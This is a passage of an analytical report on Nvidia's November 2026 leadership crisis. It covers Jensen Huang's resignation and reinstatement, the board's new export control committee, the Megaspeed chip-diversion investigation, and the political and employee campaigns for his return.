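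The Wall Street Journal reported the day before Huang resigned that the board was preparing to remove him, so the share price had already fallen to reflect the chance that he would leave. If investors think a departure is 80% likely and would reduce the company's value by 10%, the shares fall 8% before the announcement and only about another 2% afterwards. The fall on 12 November could therefore have been much smaller than the value investors placed on Huang.

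It could also have been larger, because the resignation might have made investors think that the allegations were more serious than they had believed, or that Washington would impose stricter export controls. A shareholder could have sold for either reason even if they thought Kress would run Nvidia just as well.

The jump in Nvidia's share price on 23 November is hard to attribute to Huang's return alone. His return surprised most people, as the 9% chance on Kalshi six days earlier suggests. But Trump had called for it on Sunday, when the stock market was closed, so on Monday investors were reacting to the president's support, the board's decision and senior officials' assurances to the board about national security, all at the same time. Part of the increase may have been relief that the government was less likely to punish Nvidia, which would have been valuable under any chief executive.

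Early share price moves are a poor guide to how investors will respond to a chief executive's departure or absence. When Steve Jobs resigned from Apple in August 2011, its shares dropped by more than 5% in late trading but closed less than 1% lower the next day. Investors had known for years that Jobs was ill, and Tim Cook was ready to replace him. Nvidia's late gain on 17 November was also misleading, since the shares fell heavily over the following days.

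## The new board committee on national security and export controls

The board created its export control committee on 17 November, the day Kress presented the quarterly results and Jones ruled out Huang's return. It is a standing committee, so it will outlast the board's investigation. It oversees Nvidia's national security policies, export control compliance and global trade risks.

In the announcement, Nvidia said it made the decision to have closer contact with the government and to show high standards of governance. Jones told analysts that evening that the committee would "enhance our engagement with the U.S. government", according to Lichtenberg. Nvidia did not mention Megaspeed in the announcement, but late on 16 November the Commerce and Justice departments had confirmed a criminal investigation of that company. *Nvidia's board sets up an export control committee after Huang's exit*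 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the board's decision before dawn in New York the next morning.

Delaware law gave the directors another reason. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a risk critical to the business, or if they ignore clear warnings about it. Nvidia's governance committee already oversaw trade compliance, so a shareholder would probably have to show that the directors had ignored warnings about Megaspeed.

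### Members and reporting lines

Suzanne Nora Johnson heads the committee, and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri are its other members. Nora Johnson trained as a lawyer before her career at Goldman Sachs. She joined the board in July, so she had no part in overseeing Nvidia while Megaspeed was a customer. Neal worked on government investigations as a trial lawyer. Dabiri, an engineer who studies fluid mechanics, served on President Biden's council of science advisers. None of the three made a career in export controls or intelligence, so the committee will depend heavily on the outside experts in law, national security and trade that the board told it to hire.

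Neal and Dabiri also sit on the governance committee, which Neal heads. Estrada (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* that this committee was already responsible for the kind of risk at the centre of the Megaspeed case. Two of the three directors who now have to improve the oversight were therefore already responsible for it. They know the history, but they may be reluctant to conclude that they missed something.

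The committee must meet at least once a quarter, partly with managers and partly without them. At that pace it can review policies and major cases, but not individual orders. Two existing teams, the National Security Team and the Global Trade Compliance Team, check those. Since 17 November both have reported directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on day-to-day operations. Kress was then chief executive, so for six days no one under investigation was in the reporting line between these teams and the directors.

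### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. A Singapore company called Swiftdata owns all of it, and the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Megaspeed's ownership matters because Nvidia could sell advanced chips to a Singaporean company without a US licence, but not to one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

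Megaspeed's reported assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet it reported spending less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, so it must have acquired most of those assets in another way, perhaps through supplier credit, leases or customers' deposits. This isn't evidence of smuggling, and many AI cloud companies borrow heavily. But a seller would normally want to know who was paying for so much equipment and who would use it.

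Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June. The same month, agents from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers. They carried out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be, and interviewed the businesswoman.

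The departments described her as Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. AsiaOne, citing media reports, wrote that she stopped being managing director in late 2023, but Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, so it is unclear what authority she had when Megaspeed was buying Nvidia's chips.

*U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Justice Department took the lead after the inspection and that Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. The New York Times, however, reported on 9 November that the handover came after Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators, citing the agreement of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials replied that the senior officials had not told the investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises both accounts.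 If the newspaper is right, the new committee should ask whether any director approved the general counsel's approach.

The two departments issued their joint statement of 16 November partly to answer such reports, writing that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information". They credited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with the investigation, although Commerce had begun it before he took office. They announced no charges and gave no number or value for any missing chips. The largest press estimate comes from The Information, which reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had moved at least $7.5 billion worth of chips to China (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*).

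Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could settle much of the matter if the government accepts it, because chips still in Megaspeed's data centres are not in China. Singapore's decision not to prosecute is weaker evidence in the company's favour, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls and acts only on breaches of its own laws, such as fraud.

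By mid-November Commerce had not added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that US exporters need a licence to supply. Scott Bessent told CNBC that four departments and agencies, including his own, had wanted it listed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". Senator Maria Cantwell also criticised how Commerce had handled the restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia's "no sell" list is a much weaker barrier because it stops only Nvidia's own sales. A reseller or computer maker with Nvidia chips in stock could legally sell them to a company on the list.

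Chinese companies also have a legal way to use these chips. US rules have allowed some data centres outside China to rent computing power to Chinese customers, as Estrada notes, and Megaspeed could have done so without moving any chips. BIS narrowed this option with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that exporters now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

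### Whether Nvidia complied

Nvidia maintains that it has complied with export controls, and no authority has accused it of breaking them in connection with Megaspeed. Huang had long said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. On 30 November the company referred to "possible smuggling and diversion", and three days later Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers had taken advanced chips to China.

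That admission is consistent with Nvidia's claim of compliance, because a customer can smuggle chips that the manufacturer sold legally. Whether Nvidia complied depends largely on what it knew. Under the export regulations, a company "knows" of a violation if it is certain of one or aware of a high probability of one. It also can't avoid knowledge by deliberately not asking.

The dates can support either side. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed within weeks of the request for records, which is fast for a customer of that size. But it had been selling to Megaspeed for about a year by then, and apparently stopped only after the government showed an interest. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone at Nvidia raised doubts during that year, and how their managers responded. The committee, unlike outsiders, can demand the company records that would contain any such warning.

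### The Singapore revenue

Nvidia billed $10.2 billion of sales in Singapore in the quarter to July 2025, 81% more than a year earlier, according to Rogelberg. *Nvidia’s Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026) puts the figure for the year to January 2025 at $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, which made Singapore the second-largest market after the United States. Singapore has about six million people and could not use nearly that many chips, so critics wondered where they went.

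Nvidia said that customers used Singapore "to centralize invoicing", that the products almost always went elsewhere, and that the orders came mostly from US-based customers. The figures fit this account fairly well. Customers outside the United States accounted for 50% of revenue in the July report and 31% in the October report, which was the first to sort revenue by customers' headquarters. If nearly all the Singapore revenue came from American companies, counting its 22 percentage points as US revenue would have reduced the July foreign share to about 28%. The calculation is rough because the reports cover different quarters and Nvidia also reclassified revenue from other countries.

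The Singapore line also reveals little about Megaspeed. If US-based customers ordered over 99% of the controlled data centre products billed there, as Nvidia said, all other customers accounted for at most about $100 million in the July quarter. Nvidia also blocked Megaspeed partway through that quarter. Megaspeed may have bought much of its equipment from computer makers, whose invoices could have gone to other countries. Even an accurate Singapore figure could therefore have missed most of the chips investigators are looking for.

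The change raised suspicion mainly because of its timing. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 and dropped Singapore from its accounts later that year. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that public information could not show whether one led to the other. Nvidia did not answer Rogelberg's question about it. However, the first quarterly report after June still listed Singapore, which would be a little surprising if Nvidia had been rushing to hide it.

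The Financial Times reported a far larger figure on 17 November. Nvidia's Singapore business took in $104 billion of external revenue in 2025, up 72%, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). This implies about $60 billion the year before, more than twice what Nvidia attributed to customers billed in Singapore over roughly the same period. The newspaper was probably counting everything Nvidia's Singapore company sold, including sales to customers in other countries. If so, both figures can be right, and neither shows where the chips ended up.

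On 3 December, Huang told senators that the new method was meant to show investors where the chips ultimately went. John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, objected that a customer's headquarters cannot show that, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Nvidia had warned in the October report that shipping destinations could differ from headquarters. Stark accepted that the rules allow companies to classify revenue by customer headquarters, but he considered Huang's explanation inconsistent with reports that Huang had signed or certified.

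Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia to explain the change in writing by 14 December. Nvidia has also not yet filed its latest quarterly report. On 4 December it announced that it would miss that day's deadline, and Kress said the report was still under a risk-related review, EconoTimes reported. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 9% that day.

### The additions of 23 November

When the board reinstated Huang, it announced that the export control committee was hiring lawyers with national security experience. Those lawyers, rather than the committee, will hire the other national security advisers. This is common in sensitive inquiries because legal privilege can cover an expert's work when the expert helps a lawyer give legal advice. The committee may get franker advice, but Congress and shareholders will find that advice harder to see.

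Nvidia also began looking for its first chief compliance officer. Until then, senior executives had each managed the risks in their own area, and none had compliance as their main job. Nvidia said the new officer would oversee compliance across the company and report to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee.

The arrangement was strong in one respect, because the officer would answer to independent directors and not to Huang. But it was slightly awkward that the trade compliance team reported to Nora Johnson's committee while the officer responsible for all compliance would report to Neal's. Neal and Dabiri, who sat on both committees, could pass information between them. Nora Johnson, the only member who had taken no part in the earlier oversight, would have no direct line to the new officer.

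### Huang's role after 30 November

Nvidia changed the plan a week later. It announced on 30 November that the compliance officer would "report to the CEO and Board of Directors" and oversee export controls, trade compliance and other rules. *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, described this as a change that put the officer under Huang. The report is accurate, though its headline leaves out the board. Nvidia did not answer Reuters' request for an explanation.

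| Role | 17 November | 23 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security and trade compliance teams | Export control committee, and Kress day to day | Huang replaces Kress as chief executive | No change announced |
| Chief compliance officer | Did not exist | Governance committee | Huang and the board |
| Chief security officer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Huang |
| Vice president for global intelligence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Huang |

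The vice president will lead a new team of former government employees that deals with the intelligence agencies. Nvidia has not made clear how this team relates to the existing National Security Team, which reports to the committee. If the new team takes over most of the contact with Washington, the directors could hear about the government's concerns mainly through Huang.

The export control committee still has the same members, all of them independent directors, and it can still hire its own lawyers and meet without Huang. But its information may become less independent, because its three part-time directors meet about four times a year and rely mostly on what employees tell them.

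An analyst might notice that a small cloud company has ordered far more chips than its revenue could support. Under the plan of 23 November, the compliance officer would have reported only to directors and could have taken the concern to them. Under the new plan, the officer can still do so, but works every day for a chief executive who may want the sale and may decide the officer's bonus. That could lead the officer to wait for better evidence while the chips ship, even if nobody suppresses a warning.

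Huang is a director, so an officer who reports to both him and the whole board reports to him twice. The board can easily solve this by naming a committee to receive the officer's reports, such as the governance committee, which has only independent members. Nvidia did not name one when it announced the new reporting line.

Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters it was "perfectly normal" for a compliance officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. He cared about which of them could hire, dismiss and pay the officer. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should consider much the same question when they judge a company's compliance programme. It also makes sense to involve the chief executive, because sales managers may ignore an officer who has only the directors' support, and Huang can stop a shipment with one phone call.

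John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, was far more critical. He expected the job to be "more ceremonial than substantive" and thought it could give Huang more freedom by creating a "facade of monitoring". Nobody holds the post yet, and the export control committee's direct access to the trade compliance team is evidence against his prediction. But the danger he describes is real, because lawmakers and investors may become less vigilant once the position exists, whatever its powers.

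Megaspeed is the hardest case for the new arrangement. Nvidia is still examining companies linked to it. A compliance officer who took over that work would be investigating a customer whose former executive had a relationship with the officer's boss. The board could keep Huang out of all Megaspeed matters and have the officer report on them only to Nora Johnson's committee.

Nvidia announced a more practical measure the same day, requiring cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence so that BIS can check where the chips are. Megaspeed was this kind of customer. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors so far, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, and it locates a chip without identifying who is renting it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the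 wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

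## The campaign for Huang's return and the board's refusal

Huang's supporters began pressing the board to take him back within a day of his resignation. Employees, technology executives, two investment firms and eventually Trump joined in, and on 17 November Huang publicly offered to return. Jones turned him down a few hours later. Only the directors can choose Nvidia's chief executive, but the campaign could make it harder for them to refuse.

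### Employees

The first appeals came from inside the company. Some employees wanted Huang back despite the reported affairs, according to internal correspondence that Wired reviewed and Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) describes. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia staff push board to reinstate Jensen Huang following resignation* reported that they called for his immediate reinstatement under the slogan "Bring Back the Boss". *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reported that they had left more than 1,600 comments in an internal "suggestion box" by 13 November. Nvidia has about 42,000 employees, so at most 4% of them had commented.

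Not all staff supported Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*. An internal forum is a poor way to find out how many opposed it, because opponents had good reason to keep quiet when he might soon be in charge again.

On 16 November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's board had received a letter warning that the company could lose "irreplaceable" talent. The letter also went to Huang's roughly 60 direct reports, according to the Hindustan Times republication of the story, *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026). *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* (Borja, 2026) attributes the letter to a single employee, who wrote that talent at the company "is now contemplating departing". The Wall Street Journal also reported an idea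 for a demonstration on Nvidia's campus.

Employees have no vote on who runs the company, but they can leave, and California's ban on most non-compete agreements makes that easier. At least one engineer left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*. The engineer objected to the board's silence, which the directors could have addressed by explaining Huang's exit, without rehiring him.

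Many people had in mind OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of its about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Nvidia's directors faced a much weaker threat because a far smaller share of the staff had spoken up and no company had publicly offered to hire them all.

### The petition and the "war room"

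The largest public effort was an open letter called "Stand With Jensen". Its anonymous organisers described themselves as current and former employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang had endorsed them, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026). They wanted the board to reinstate Huang while the investigation continued, unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests. They also asked the directors to disclose the inquiry's scope, independence and timetable, and to let Huang respond before they made a final decision.

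An Nvidia employee built the website with Replit, a service for creating software with AI. On Friday 13 November the site struggled with the traffic, and someone asked Replit's Amjad Masad for help. He found that the site accepted only 200 signatures a minute, removed the limit and added a test to keep out bots, according to *The Campaign to Bring Back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* (Winkler, 2026).

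The petition passed 150,000 signatures on Sunday evening, reached 175,000 by Monday morning and had passed 190,000 when CBS News ran *Jensen Huang breaks silence after resigning from Nvidia*. As of Sunday, more than 7,500 signatories had described themselves as current employees, which would be about 18% of the workforce, and more than 80,000 as shareholders. These figures are unreliable because nobody verified the affiliations, the site added a bot test only after it was already busy, and some people on the list, including prominent Nvidia employees, told Winkler that they had never signed. The petition shows that Huang had a lot of public support, but the board could not use it to estimate how many engineers would resign.

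Winkler confirmed that the signatures of Masad, Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, Shopify chief executive Tobias Lütke and Epic Games chief executive Tim Sweeney were real. Elon Musk announced on X that he was signing. The next day he wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", and that the company would lose some of them without Huang.

Musk's companies buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so he may know something about how Huang does business. But Nvidia had $390 billion of supply commitments on its books, which would not normally include informal promises. If Musk was right, the handshakes probably concerned favours beyond the contracts, such as first access to extra memory chips during a shortage. Losing those favours could hurt Nvidia, though the effects would take more than a few days to notice.

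A smaller group worked in private. The Financial Times reported that Huang had discussed a comeback with confidants, and an ally described a "war room" of senior Silicon Valley executives who would lobby for his return and seek support at the top of the government. According to Landymore, the ally said that Huang backed the effort and that "everyone that matters in tech outside the frontier labs loves Jensen". That exception is large because the frontier labs, which build the most advanced AI models, are among the biggest users of Nvidia's chips.

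Altman, who runs one of them, did not endorse Huang's return. He called Huang a longtime hero and expressed sympathy, but said he did not know enough to judge and that the industry would ultimately be fine without Huang leading Nvidia, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia torpedoes Trump-backed push to bring back ex-CEO embroiled in spy scandal* (2026).

### Investors

The investors Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management made a more modest request in a letter that Gerstner published on 13 November, urging the board to pursue a "slow, measured, and deliberate process". They wanted the board to consider Huang's return but did not ask for his immediate reinstatement, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. They expected Kress to lead the company capably in the meantime and acknowledged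 that the final decision belonged to the board.

Altimeter held 9.4 million Nvidia shares at the end of June and Atreides 1.2 million. Together these shares were worth about $2.1 billion but made up only about 0.04% of the company. Jones alone owned around seven million. The two firms therefore had little voting power, and their letter mattered mainly because other investors might agree with it. Baker had also signed the petition, so the two appeals were not entirely separate.

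The firms mainly argued that the board should not replace Huang before it knew the facts. "There are more questions about recent events than answers," they wrote, as quoted in *Investors push for Jensen Huang to be reinstated as Nvidia CEO* (Carter, 2026). This was sensible advice while the board's investigation was still open, but it favoured Huang less clearly than the firms suggested, because it was also a reason not to reinstate him yet.

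### Trump and his administration

On Monday 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, reporters asked him whether Nvidia should reinstate Huang. He said, "I would certainly not mind seeing that," and added that Huang had "learned a big lesson", Winkler reported. He also questioned whether the businesswoman was really a spy. Trump approved of Huang's return but did not demand it that day. He went further on 22 November, the day before the board reversed itself.

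A president cannot appoint a company's chief executive, but Trump's administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and his Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed. With his remark, Trump let the directors know that they could bring Huang back without angering the White House, or at least the president. He also made refusing riskier, because Nvidia would soon need his government's approval for something else.

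Other officials wanted the opposite, so directors who hoped to follow Washington's wishes would have had trouble identifying them. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had urged the board to choose an outsider. He had also spoken of a "culture of noncompliance" with export controls at Nvidia. On the other side, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote on 12 November that "the spy narrative is collapsing already" and called for an inquiry into who had leaked the classified memo, according to Carter.

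Musk may have had a chance to argue Huang's case in person that week, since CNBC expected him to accompany Trump to a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. US officials said Trump did not plan to raise the suspected spy affair with Xi Jinping there, according to Ya Libnan.

### Whether Nvidia should take him back

Huang's supporters argued that he was uniquely valuable and that the board had treated him unfairly. The first claim had some support outside the campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia board chairman confirms to investors that Huang will not return*, analysts told Reuters that Huang had personally controlled Nvidia's chip plans, customer deals and relations with Washington for three decades, and that poor execution was now a bigger risk than weak demand for AI. Still, Nvidia had planned its next two generations of chips and sold nearly everything it could make,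 so a new chief executive would have had some time to learn.

The petition's organisers argued that removing Huang was unfair because nobody had shown them evidence that the businesswoman worked for a foreign intelligence service. They wrote that "suspicion or association alone is not a sufficient basis for ending Jensen's leadership". Nvidia had not yet given a reason for his departure, so they could reasonably assume that the board had removed him as a suspected security risk. Their objection would have been strong if that had been the reason, but it does not cover relationships with employees, which do not depend on secret evidence. One of Huang's own allies admitted to the Financial Times that an affair with a subordinate is "a fireable offense".

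The most detailed case against Huang's return was *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros* (George, 2026), by Bill George, Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and two others. They pointed out that Nvidia's code of conduct, which opens with a letter from Huang, lists "personal relationships" as a conflict of interest. They argued that an affair between a boss and a direct report compromises the subordinate and makes colleagues wonder who has earned a promotion, and cited Hewlett-Packard, McDonald's, Intel and Nestlé, whose boards had removed chief executives over such matters.

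These critics had supported Altman's return to OpenAI and Steve Jobs's return to Apple, but they considered Huang's circumstances "materially different", mainly because of China. They cited shipment records, reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, that linked Megaspeed to Chinese buyers' orders for almost $12 billion of top-end Nvidia chips from early 2024 to mid-2025. They also cited documents, reviewed by Bloomberg, in which a company founded by the businesswoman told China's central-bank credit registry that it held servers in Shanghai containing banned Nvidia chips.

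If accurate, these records make it much more likely that restricted chips reached China through people Huang knew, but they do not show that he was aware of it. George and his co-authors argued that it hardly mattered whether the businesswoman was a spy, because the chip sales were alarming either way. Their argument is more persuasive than the espionage allegation, since investigators can trace servers and invoices, but it leads to a different conclusion from theirs. If the main question is what Huang knew about the sales, the board had reason to wait for its lawyers before either reinstating him or ruling him out permanently.

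The opponents of Huang's return had the better argument in the short term, because the board's investigation was easier to run without him in charge. The supporters' best point was that the board went five days without explaining the departure of a founder it had publicly endorsed the previous Sunday.

### Huang's offer and Jones's answer

The board seemed to have decided against Huang's return before he asked. On 16 November a person familiar with its thinking told The Washington Post, "The board is not considering bringing Jensen back," according to Raw Story.

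Huang made his offer anyway on the morning of 17 November. In his first public statement since resigning, he apologised to the board and said he would return if the directors asked him, according to *‘I own my mistakes’* (Constantin, 2026). His condition was that they find his return best for Nvidia's shareholders and employees, the company and America. He was due to answer questions from House committees behind closed doors two weeks later, according to *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored’ to return as CEO* (Gioino, 2026).

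Huang worded the offer respectfully, but he put pressure on the board by publishing it rather than sending it in a private letter. The timing, on the day of the quarterly results, ensured that investors would want an answer that evening. The public offer also made it harder for the directors to say that he had moved on.

Jones answered the campaign at the start of the call with analysts. He said that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" and then gave Huang's conduct as the reason for the resignation. Reuters described this as a forceful response. Jones had practical reasons to be firm. Kress needed employees to accept her decisions, and the search firm would have struggled to interest good candidates in a job that Huang might reclaim.

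However, Jones had only described what the board intended that day. He had not promised that it would never change its mind. Directors have a continuing duty to act in the company's interests, so they generally cannot commit to never appointing a particular chief executive. But the statement had to be true when Jones made it, because investors were trading on it. If a majority of directors had already planned to bring Huang back, Nvidia could have faced another lawsuit for misleading investors.

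### The reported split among directors

That same day, Semafor reported that three directors were pushing for Huang's return. According to Dina, Semafor's Reed Albergotti and Rohan Goswami relied on people familiar with the matter, who also said Huang had spoken to at least one director before the results came out. According to Kommersant's *Semafor* (2026), they had discussed his return shortly before he made his public offer.

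Jones had just told investors that the board accepted the resignation unanimously. Both accounts can be true, because accepting a resignation and refusing to rehire someone are separate decisions, and Jones used "unanimously" only for the first. A director could have thought on 11 November that Huang had to leave, and decided a week later, after the petition and the fall in the share price, that Nvidia needed him back.

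The board's acceptance of Huang's resignation was also partly a formality, since he did not need its consent to resign. A director who disliked the outcome had little to gain from dissenting and could avoid an embarrassing public split by going along with the others.

After Huang left, the board had ten directors, and it normally acts by a majority of those present. With everyone attending, his supporters needed six votes but had only three, and a tie would have left Kress in charge.

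Semafor's report relies on anonymous sources, and anyone campaigning for Huang had a motive to exaggerate the board's division, since undecided directors are more likely to switch sides if they think others already have. But the report gives a specific number, and Nvidia's reversal six days later makes it more plausible that the board had been divided.

The reported conversation is troubling in itself. A former chief executive may talk to directors, but some of Nvidia's directors were overseeing an investigation into Huang. If he lobbied one of them, critics would have good reason to doubt the investigating committee's independence. Semafor's sources did not identify the director, and Nvidia has not disclosed who sits on the committee.

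### What shareholders could have done

Shareholders could get a different chief executive only by replacing directors and hoping that the new ones chose differently.

| Method | Requirement | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a special meeting | Together hold 15% of the stock for a year | Weeks or months after a valid request |
| Remove directors | Win a majority of the shares at a meeting | At the special or annual meeting |
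| Put candidates on the company's ballot | Hold 3% for three years | Nominations from February 2027 |
| Vote against sitting directors | Own any voting shares | Annual meeting, usually in June |

A special meeting was the only way to force a vote before the next annual meeting, and the 15% threshold is high for a company of Nvidia's size. It came to about 3.6 billion shares, worth roughly $560 billion at the 17 November price. To reach it on their own, the 80,000 self-described shareholders who had signed the petition by 15 November would have needed an average of about 45,000 shares each, worth about $7 million.

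Huang's stake of about 3.6% would have been enough if combined with those of both BlackRock and Vanguard, which each held more than 7%, but not with only one of them. Neither was likely to join him, because large index fund managers usually tell the SEC that they do not seek to influence who controls a company. They could lose the simpler reporting rules that come with that status if they joined a campaign to replace the board.

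Even with enough support to call a meeting, Huang's allies would have had to wait while Nvidia checked who owned the shares and for how long, set a date and sent every shareholder a formal notice. They would then have needed far more than 15% of the shares to remove directors at the meeting. Delaware law generally allows a majority of the shares to remove directors without giving a reason if all directors stand for election each year, as they do at Nvidia.

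No shareholder appears to have demanded a special meeting or proposed rival directors between 13 and 22 November. Gerstner and Baker did not threaten to do either. Huang could have used his own shares to start a fight for control, but he left the decision to the board. The directors' more realistic worry was the 2027 annual meeting, when investors who blamed them for losing Huang, or for failing to supervise him, could vote against them.

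## The board's decision to reinstate Huang

Nvidia's ten directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back, five days after Jones told analysts that they did not intend to. The board voted on the evening of Sunday 22 November, according to a Semafor report summarised in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026). Nvidia announced the result before the stock market opened on Monday, and Huang took over again immediately.

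If Semafor was right that only three directors wanted Huang back on 17 November, the other seven changed their votes in less than a week. Only three of those seven had to switch to create a majority. The last few may have gone along to avoid a public split, so the unanimous vote does not show that all ten were equally convinced.

### The stated grounds

Nvidia gave two reasons for the decision. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead the company. They had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

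The first ground reversed something Jones had told employees days earlier. On 18 November he said the directors had acted over Huang's personal conduct and a "lack of candor", according to *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* (Tian, Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026). Nvidia has not disclosed what Huang then told the directors, how often they met him or whether Joon Kim, the lawyer leading the board's investigation, took part.

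The directors could not reliably tell from meetings alone whether Huang was being candid, because a person can leave something out and still seem forthcoming. They needed to compare his answers with his messages, his travel records and what other employees remembered, and Kim had not finished that work. The directors may have judged Huang correctly, but Nvidia has given outsiders no way to check.

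Hardly anyone had doubted Huang's ability to lead, so that part of the first ground does little to explain why the board reinstated him. Jones had said conduct was the reason for the resignation on 17 November, and the directors did not write on 23 November that their view of the conduct had changed.

The second ground makes sense as a response to a new risk the directors took on by rehiring Huang, even though Nvidia had never given national security as a reason for his departure. If prosecutors had charged him a month later, or officials had treated Nvidia as compromised, shareholders would have asked why the board had not checked. Mollman points out in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia identified neither the officials who gave the input nor the information behind it.

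### From 18 to 22 November

On Wednesday 18 November the board's position still looked firm. Jones had refused Huang's offer the day before, a search firm was looking for a successor, and Trump was in China. By Friday Trump was back at the White House, where he told reporters that he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". Mollman reports that Trump also said he had discussed Huang with Xi Jinping, and that Xi had called Huang a brilliant man.

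*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, Associated Press, 2026) attributes several motives to Trump. He had staked the country's economic growth on AI and worried about the fall in the stock market. He resented that Huang had lost his company over extramarital affairs. He also feared that a Chinese firm would hire Huang. This fear was probably exaggerated, because US rules have required Americans since 2022 to get a licence before they help to make advanced chips in China, and Huang's fortune consists mostly of Nvidia shares.

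The New York Times reported that Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang, and that the two spoke privately over the weekend. Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*, summarises that account and adds that an ally of Huang set up a 45-minute call between them. Vance then tried to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges.

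Vance had worked in Silicon Valley before he entered politics, and the White House thought he had the stature to help directors "overcome their reservations", as Madhani and Rugaber put it. Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's description of "a frantic 48 hours" in which Trump, Vance and other officials passed on assurances from Attorney General Todd Blanche to board members.

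Only a handful of senior officials knew about the talks. Stanciuc writes that the participants kept Kress out of them. They had a reasonable excuse, since she had no seat on the board and would lose the top job if the talks succeeded. But she was running the company that weekend and could have told the directors how customers, suppliers and engineers were behaving. Nvidia has not disclosed whether anyone asked her. The talks stayed secret enough that betting market odds flipped only within minutes of the announcement.

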